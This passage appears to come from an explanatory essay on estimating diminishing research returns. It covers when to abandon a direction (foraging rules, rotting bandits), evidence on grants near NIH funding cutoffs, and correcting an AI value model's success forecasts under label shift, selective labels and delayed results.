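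Estimating the return from other directions is harder still. As Eliassen (2009) points out, Charnov's theorem assumes that foragers already know how good other places are and does not explain how they find out. A value model trained on many directions could supply this estimate, but if its training records came from the field's productive early years, the estimate would be too high and the laboratory would leave each direction too soon. If the model overestimated only the current direction's return, the laboratory would stay too long. If it overestimated both by the same proportion, the errors would cancel and the laboratory would leave at the right time.

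People deviate from the rule even in simple games, where they can practice and the payoffs fall smoothly. Scholey and colleagues reanalyzed data from 68 people and 8 rats and found that both the people and the rats left at widely varying times in identical situations. Random variation in their choices was enough to explain this.

A more serious problem for research is that the rule assumes falling payoffs. Progress along an S-shaped curve starts slowly and then speeds up, so early payoffs rise. Suppose a new method will gain 0.5, 1, 4, 6 and 3 points in its first five experiments, and the laboratory can get 2 points per experiment elsewhere. The new method is better because it averages 2.9 points, but a laboratory that looked only one experiment ahead would reject it. For a young direction, the value model therefore has to forecast a series of experiments.

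### Grants near the funding line

A laboratory that runs experiments in sequence can use the latest ones to estimate its marginal return. Public funders pay for thousands of projects at once, so they need another method. Many agencies rank applications by reviewers' scores and fund them from the top until the money runs out. A slightly larger budget would fund the projects just below the cutoff.

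Economists compare grant applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups have almost the same scores, so any later difference in output is probably due to the grants. Suppose the average grant holder publishes ten papers in five years, applicants just above the cutoff publish eight, and those just below publish seven. The average output is ten papers per grant, but one more grant adds only one paper, because the applicant would have published seven without it.

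The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren took this approach in 2011 with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that a grant led to only about one additional publication over the next five years. They caution that this probably understates the grants' effect, because some rejected applicants may have found other funding. In Chile, researchers using a similar comparison found that grants increased the number of publications but not their quality.

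These results show what a grant adds, but not whether projects near the funding cutoff are less productive than those at the top. As with oil pools, payoffs fall with each additional project only if the best ones tend to come first. If they don't, a funder can use its average project's output to predict the next one's. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, examined 102,740 grants whose applications had scored in the top 20% and found that the scores were poor at separating productive projects from unproductive ones. A project just above the cutoff may therefore be about as productive as one near the top.

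Drug development offers some support for this. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes a study he did with three co-authors on the lowest-scoring 40% of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007. For more than half of the new drugs they examined from this century, the developers cited at least one publication that those grants funded. But developers may cite research they could have done without, and only 14 drugs have patents that directly acknowledge support from the low-scoring grants.

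A laboratory could estimate its own marginal returns by funding a few proposals just below its usual cutoff. If a value model ranks 30 proposals and the budget covers ten, for example, the laboratory could set aside a little extra money each round to run the 11th and 12th. If these do about as well as the top ten over many rounds, a larger budget would be about as productive as the current one, and the model's ranking adds little near the cutoff. If they do much worse, the top ten's average return would be a poor reason to expand the budget.

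### Predicting the next gain from recent results

A forecast of one direction's payoff based on only a few recent results may reflect luck, while a forecast based on a longer record includes payoffs from before the decline. Statisticians study this trade-off as a *rotting bandit* problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and learns each one's payoff only by trying it. In *Rotting Bandits* (2017), an option's expected payoff can fall each time someone chooses it but can never rise.

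If the expected payoffs were known, the best strategy would be to always choose the option with the highest next payoff, as *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) explains. With A and B, that means two experiments in A, for 10 and 5 points, and then only B. Looking one step ahead is enough because switching carries no penalty and an option's payoffs never rise.

When the payoffs are unknown, *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) averages the latest result, the latest two, the latest three and so on. It adds an allowance for luck to each average, which is larger when there are fewer results. Because payoffs can only fall, each of these sums is a probable upper limit on the next payoff, and the algorithm uses the lowest. Suppose the allowance is 3 points for one result and shrinks with the square root of the number of results:

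| Results averaged | Upper limit for A | Upper limit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 1 | 1.0 + 3.0 = 4.0 | 3.0 + 3.0 = 6.0 |
| Latest 2 | 1.5 + 2.1 = **3.6** | 3.0 + 2.1 = 5.1 |
| Latest 3 | 2.7 + 1.7 = 4.4 | 3.0 + 1.7 = 4.7 |
| All 4 | 4.5 + 1.5 = 6.0 | 3.0 + 1.5 = **4.5** |

The algorithm chooses B because B's lowest limit (4.5) is higher than A's (3.6). It uses a short record for A, whose payoffs have fallen, and the full record for B, whose payoffs have not.

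*An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (2024) uses a similar estimate in a rule for when to leave an option, for cases where new options never run out. Its algorithm stays with one option until the lowest limit drops below a threshold, then discards that option and tries a new one.

Some AI research agents already use simpler versions. *AdaEvolve* (2026) divides computing power among lines of search according to a moving average of their recent improvements. But a moving average lags behind a steep decline. If each new estimate is halfway between the old estimate and the latest result, the estimate for A after four experiments is 2.9, barely below the estimate for B and far above the 0.5 that A will probably yield.

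*MLEvolve* (2026) changes its approach after a set number of attempts without improvement. The right number is hard to choose. For example, Safdar and Saadeldin's agent failed in all of experiments 14 to 20, then gained 0.68 points in experiment 21, the largest gain of the last stage. A limit of five failures would have ended the search before that gain, and a limit of ten would have let it run until experiment 40.

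A value model could improve on these rules by combining the recent record with the content of the proposal. Developers would train it to predict each experiment's gain from what was known beforehand. Direction A would supply three examples: after a gain of 10 the correct prediction is 5, after 10 and 5 it is 2, and after 10, 5 and 2 it is 1. From many directions like A and B, the model could learn how quickly payoffs usually fall and what distinguishes the directions where they stay steady.

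The records would have to include failures, which researchers often don't report, as gains of 0. Dividing each gain by the experiment's cost would keep expensive experiments from looking better than they are. Developers could also have the model predict the total gain of the next five experiments, which depends less on luck than the gain of the next one alone and doesn't rule out directions that start slowly. They should probably supply past results as a short table instead of a full transcript, since *PACEvolve* (2026) reports that agents make worse decisions as failed attempts accumulate in their context.

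The model also needs a record of each experiment's conditions. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 by turning off two techniques that blend training images. With a larger model and 100 image categories, turning one of the techniques back on gained 0.77 points. These results would look contradictory in a record that left out model size and the image set.

We can use the agent's record to roughly compare forecasts based on all its results with forecasts based on recent ones. The figures are in points per experiment.

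| Forecast made after | From all results so far | From the latest stage only | Actual yield of the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experiments | 3.81 | 3.81 | 0.23 |
| 13 experiments | 1.88 | 0.23 | 0.034 |
| 42 experiments | 0.61 | 0.034 | 0.071 |

After 13 experiments, the forecast based on all results was 55 times too high, while the forecast based on the latest stage was about seven times too high. Safdar and Saadeldin drew the boundaries between stages afterward, which somewhat biases the comparison in favor of the latest-stage forecast. After 42 experiments, the latest-stage forecast was half the actual yield, because the agent was about to receive new tools and instructions.

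## Correcting success forecasts when fewer experiments succeed

A value model trained on results from a period when more experiments succeeded will overestimate later experiments' chances of success. Retraining it takes many new results, which a laboratory may not have yet. If the model forecasts a probability of success, its developers may be able to correct it using a single number, the new base rate. This correction doesn't apply to a model that has only learned to rank ideas from the same period, because it doesn't forecast a probability.

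### Replacing the old base rate

The correction assumes *label shift*, a change in how often each outcome occurs but not in what experiments with that outcome look like. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of pneumonia. During an outbreak, more people have pneumonia but its symptoms stay the same, so a model trained beforehand will probably underestimate how many patients have it.

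Bayes' rule separates the base rate from the evidence in a proposal:

odds of success = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a forecast of 80% means odds of 4. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more common a proposal's features are among successes than among failures. Label shift leaves this ratio unchanged, so

new odds = old odds × new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds

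The AI agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied succeeded in 9 of its first 13 experiments and 6 of the next 29. The base-rate odds therefore fell from 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 to 6 ÷ 23 = 0.26. If a model trained on the first period gives a later proposal an 80% chance, the corrected odds are

4 × 0.26 ÷ 2.25 = 0.46

which is a probability of 0.46 ÷ 1.46, or about 32%. The proposal still looks better than average, but the average has fallen from 69% to 21%. The same correction turns a forecast of 50% into 10% and a forecast of 95% into 69%.

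The correction multiplies the odds of every proposal by the same number, so it can't change their ranking. The ranking can change if each research direction has its own base rate. Suppose direction A's base rate fell from 9 in 13 to 6 in 29, while direction B's stayed at 9 in 13. A proposal in A with a forecast of 80% drops to 32%, while a proposal in B with a forecast of 60% stays at 60% and now ranks higher.

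Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, prove that the correction works with a separate rate for each group if successes and failures within each group look the same as before. In their example, the share of people with a disease rises from 40% to 50% among older people and falls from 20% to 10% among younger people. The two groups are equally large, so the overall rate stays at 30%. If the old model gave one person in each group a 30% chance of having the disease, the corrected forecasts are 39% for the older person and 16% for the younger one. Someone who checked only the overall rate would see no need for a correction. A laboratory could make the same mistake if a new tool raised the success rate in one research direction while another ran out of easy discoveries.

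### Estimating the base rate without new results

A laboratory can sometimes estimate the new base rate before running any new experiments, by counting how many new proposals the model flags as likely successes. Some of these flags are false alarms, so

share flagged = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The *true positive rate* is the share of successes that the model flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of failures that it flags. Developers can measure both on past experiments that they kept out of training. Rearranging the equation gives

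base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the true positive rate is 0.8, the false positive rate is 0.3 and the model flags 40% of new proposals. The estimated base rate is (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3), or 20%. Out of 100 proposals, 20 would succeed and 80 would fail, and the model would flag 16 of the successes and 24 of the failures.

Statisticians call this the confusion-matrix method, after the table of predicted and actual outcomes that supplies the two rates. Epidemiologists used a version of it in the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues proved limits on its error and showed that it works even with a biased or badly calibrated model, as long as the model predicts success at different rates for experiments that succeed and experiments that fail.

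The estimate becomes less reliable as the true and false positive rates get closer together. With 100 new proposals, chance typically moves the flagged share by about 5 percentage points. Dividing by the difference between the rates, 0.5, gives an error of about 10 points in the base rate. If the difference were only 0.1, the error would be about 50 points, and the estimate would be useless. A difference that small could easily occur in research, where leading models are still close to chance at some kinds of judgment.

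An earlier paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, uses the forecasts themselves instead of counting flags. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with the old base rate.
2. Correct the forecast for every new proposal, using the current estimate of the base rate.
3. Average the corrected forecasts to get a new estimate.
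4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

A model with the same true and false positive rates, trained when 9 in 13 experiments succeeded, gives flagged proposals an 86% chance of success and the others 39%. If it flags 40% of new proposals, its average forecast is 58%, which becomes the next estimate of the base rate. Adjusting the forecasts to that base rate and averaging them again gives 48%, and the next two rounds give 41% and 36%. After about 30 rounds the estimate settles at 20%, the same as the estimate from counting flags. The two methods can disagree when forecasts take many different values, because counting flags treats a forecast of 55% the same as one of 95%.

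Saerens and colleagues trained models on data split evenly between two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20%. On an artificial dataset, their method estimated this share at 21.4% and the confusion-matrix method at 24.2%. On three medical datasets, their method's estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%, and the confusion-matrix method's from 21.5% to 31.3%. Correcting the forecasts raised accuracy on the diabetes data from 67% to 76%.

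The results are encouraging, but the researchers created the change themselves by altering how many cases of each class they included. The cases within each class still looked the same, so the label shift assumption held by design.

### Newer methods and gradual change

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, treat the model's most confident predictions as correct and count the predicted outcomes to get a first estimate of how common each outcome is. They then work through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with the latest estimate and adding it to the count. This method was more accurate than that of Saerens and colleagues on two standard sets of images. However, it relies on the model having many confident predictions that are almost always right, which is realistic for handwritten digits but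 much less so for research proposals.

A single estimate of the base rate also doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) calculates a range of plausible base rates that accounts for the limited size of both the old and new datasets. The method also needs a slightly weaker assumption than label shift. Successes and failures may look different from before, as long as the model's forecasts for each group have the same distribution as before.

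All these methods estimate one base rate for a whole batch of cases, but depletion is usually gradual. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that batch methods do not handle a rate that keeps changing as data arrive. In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) update the estimate after every new case and show that faster adaptation reduces accuracy.

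A running average of experimental results has the same problem. Suppose the base rate suddenly falls to 20%. An average that moves a tenth of the way toward each new result closes 88% of the gap to the new rate within 20 experiments, but is then typically off by about 9 percentage points. An average that moves only a hundredth of the way is typically off by about 3 points once it has adjusted, but it closes just 18% of the gap in the first 20 experiments. The faster average is better for a direction that agents might exhaust in days, and the slower one for a field that changes over decades.

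Methods for gradual change still assume label shift. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) allows the base rate to change at every step but requires the cases within each outcome to look the same throughout, which is probably not true as a field is depleted.

### When the remaining successes look different

Depletion removes the easy successes first, and the harder ones that remain may not resemble them. Suppose a model flags 90% of easy successes and 40% of hard ones. In the early years, 100 proposals include about 55 easy successes and 14 hard ones, so the model's true positive rate is about 0.8. Later, 100 proposals include only 4 easy successes and 16 hard ones, so the base rate has fallen from about 69% to 20% and the true positive rate has fallen to 0.5.

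If the false positive rate is still 0.3, the model now flags

0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 34%

of proposals. A laboratory that still assumes a true positive rate of 0.8 will estimate the base rate at (0.34 − 0.3) ÷ 0.5, or 8%. The estimate is less than half the real rate, because the method takes the missing flags as evidence of missing successes.

Knowing the real base rate would not fully solve the problem. The table shows the forecasts that the correction produces with each rate.

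| Proposals | Forecast if the estimated base rate is 8% | Forecast if the estimated base rate is 20% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19% | 40% | 29% |
| Not flagged | 2% | 7% | 15% |

Even with the right base rate, the forecasts are too high for flagged proposals and too low for the others. Half the remaining successes are now among the proposals the model does not flag. A laboratory that followed either set of forecasts might never try those proposals.

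Medical tests show a similar pattern. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) reports that a test developed where a disease is common typically detects a smaller share of cases, and raises fewer false alarms among healthy people, when it is used where the disease is rarer. If the false positive rate in the research example also fell, to 0.2, the model would flag only 26% of proposals and the formula would return minus 8%. The laboratory could at least tell from this impossible result that its assumptions were wrong.

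Depletion can also cause the opposite error. Many proposals read the same as ones that succeeded earlier, but now fail because someone has already made the improvement. In the extreme case, where researchers keep submitting exactly the same kinds of proposals as in the early years, the model still flags 65% of them and the formula still returns a base rate of 69%, even if only 20% now succeed. No method that uses only the proposals can detect this drop, because the proposals haven't changed. Developers would need new results, or a model that also receives a description of what researchers have already achieved.

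The estimate is therefore too low when new kinds of success replace old ones and too high when familiar ideas stop working. Both could happen in the same field, so the model's developers can't just adjust the estimate in one direction.

Drug discovery provides some evidence of how research data change over time. *Temporal Distribution Shift in Real-World Pharmaceutical Data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) examines the results of 15 laboratory tests at AstraZeneca, dividing each test's history into five periods. Seven of the tests belonged to particular drug projects, and the other eight measured general properties such as solubility. The share of desirable compounds and the chemistry of the compounds generally changed more in the project tests. The desirable share rose in some projects and fell in others.

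The study also used more recent results to recalibrate the forecasts. This improved them for 8 of the 15 tests, but tended to help less when the next period's compounds differed more from earlier ones. It didn't change the ranking of compounds. The study compared all compounds from different periods, not successes and failures separately, so it doesn't directly test label shift. But it suggests that research projects often change what they try at the same time as their success rates change.

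One possible solution is to estimate the shares of easy and hard successes separately. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* does this by treating each outcome as a mixture of subclasses whose shares can change. In the example, however, the model flags 40% of hard successes and 30% of failures, so it can barely tell the two apart. The method also can't identify a kind of success that was absent from the training data.

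### Results that are missing or late

New results would reveal many of these errors, but a laboratory sees results only for the experiments it runs. Statisticians call such results *selective labels*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) compares the problem to an old one in medicine. Doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already seem ill, which can make a cheaper test look more or less accurate than it is.

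Suppose the laboratory in the example runs only the flagged proposals. It sees 10 successes in 34 experiments and may conclude that the base rate is 29%, when the rate for all proposals is 20%. It learns nothing about the other 66 proposals, 10 of which would also have succeeded. Its own results show only that between 10 and 76 of the 100 proposals would have succeeded.

Retraining on selected results can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the decision-maker accepts only one kind of case, and all the accepted cases succeed. Training on those results alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, because the data contain no failures. A laboratory that ran only its safest experiments could produce an overconfident value model in the same way.

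If researchers recorded everything that influenced their choices, developers could give more weight to the kinds of proposals the researchers rarely ran. But researchers may have acted on a hunch or an unrecorded pilot experiment. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when the person choosing has information the model lacks, the data may support only a range of answers.

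Selection can also make methods for estimating base rates fail. In *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm* (2022), Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani tested the method of Saerens and colleagues on document collections in which a model had chosen which documents experts should label. They report that the method failed to improve the forecasts because of the kind of documents the model had chosen, not because of the size of the change in the base rate. In *SALt* (2023), Molinari and Esuli report that a version adapted to this kind of selection did better, letting experts stop reviewing much earlier than existing methods did while still finding the required share of relevant documents. This is good evidence that developers can correct for selection when they know how it works, but laboratories rarely document their choices so well.

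Delayed results cause a different error. Suppose the base rate falls by 5 percentage points a year and each result takes three years to arrive. The rate estimated from the latest results will then be about 15 points too high, however many results there are.

Using early citation counts avoids waiting for final counts but can make success look too rare. Suppose 20% of papers eventually receive 100 citations, but only 30% of those do so within a year. Then 6% of one-year-old papers will look successful. Developers could divide that 6% by 0.3 to recover the 20%, but only if papers still gain citations at the same pace as before. They still would not know which of the other papers will succeed.

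### The cost of better estimates

A laboratory can avoid selective labels by running a small random sample of proposals, regardless of their forecasts. If the real base rate is 20%, 50 random experiments will estimate it to within about 11 percentage points. The computing would cost about $94 if each experiment takes 45 minutes on a chip that costs $2.50 an hour. The laboratory would also give up about five successes in the example, because 50 random experiments yield about 10 successes, compared with about 15 from 50 flagged ones.

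If the laboratory already has results for 100 flagged proposals, it would learn more by sampling only from the unflagged ones. Testing 50 of those and combining the results with the existing ones would reduce the margin of error to about 7 points. Only about 8 of the 50 would succeed, but the results would also show whether the model was overlooking good ideas.

In *Early Recall Estimation and Stopping in Technology-Assisted Reviews via Ranker-Sampler Fusion*, Di Nunzio (2026) proposes a similar combination for document searches. A model first estimates how many relevant documents remain, and a random sample then corrects the estimate. Di Nunzio had not yet tested the method on standard benchmarks.

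Some experiments cost much more than others, so a laboratory might not want to sample them all at the same rate. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which concerns the risk of very bad outcomes, ranks missing results by how much uncertainty each would remove for its cost. A laboratory could likewise sample more heavily from groups of cheap experiments, but it should still choose at random within each group and weight each group's results by the group's size.

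Using recent results that the laboratory already has requires no new experiments, but there may be too few of them. Six successes in 29 experiments are compatible with a base rate from about 10% to 38%. The forecast that fell from 80% to 32% could therefore reasonably have fallen to anything between 16% and 53%, even if label shift held exactly. Adding older results would narrow the range but bring back the more successful years that the correction was supposed to remove.

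The laboratory can still use a few results to check whether a correction improves its forecasts. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) presents a test for this that has no fixed sample size. After each experiment, the laboratory divides the probability that the corrected forecast gave to the actual outcome by the probability that the original forecast gave it. For a proposal whose forecast fell from 80% to 32%, the ratio is 0.68 ÷ 0.20, or 3.4, if the proposal fails, and 0.32 ÷ 0.80, or 0.4, if it succeeds.

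The laboratory multiplies these numbers together as results arrive. If the original forecasts were right, the product would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the laboratory can check it after every experiment. Three failures in a row with these forecasts would bring the product to about 39.

According to *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026), the test evaluates the corrected forecasts directly, so label shift does not have to hold exactly. If the test does not reach the threshold, it is inconclusive, because there may be too few results. A correction can pass and still be too pessimistic, because it only has to beat the original forecasts.

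Separate estimates for each direction need even more data. Suppose a laboratory has 30 recent results spread evenly over five directions, each with a true base rate of 20%. Each direction has a 26% chance of showing no successes in its six experiments, so the laboratory should expect at least one direction to look exhausted by chance.

An AI model can reduce the risk of underrating a direction after only a few experiments by combining that direction's results with the overall success rate. If the overall rate is 20%, for example, the model could add one imaginary success and four imaginary failures to each direction's record. A direction with no successes in six experiments would then get an estimate of 1 in 11, or 9%, instead of 0%. However, the estimate for a direction that really is exhausted will stay too high until more failures accumulate.
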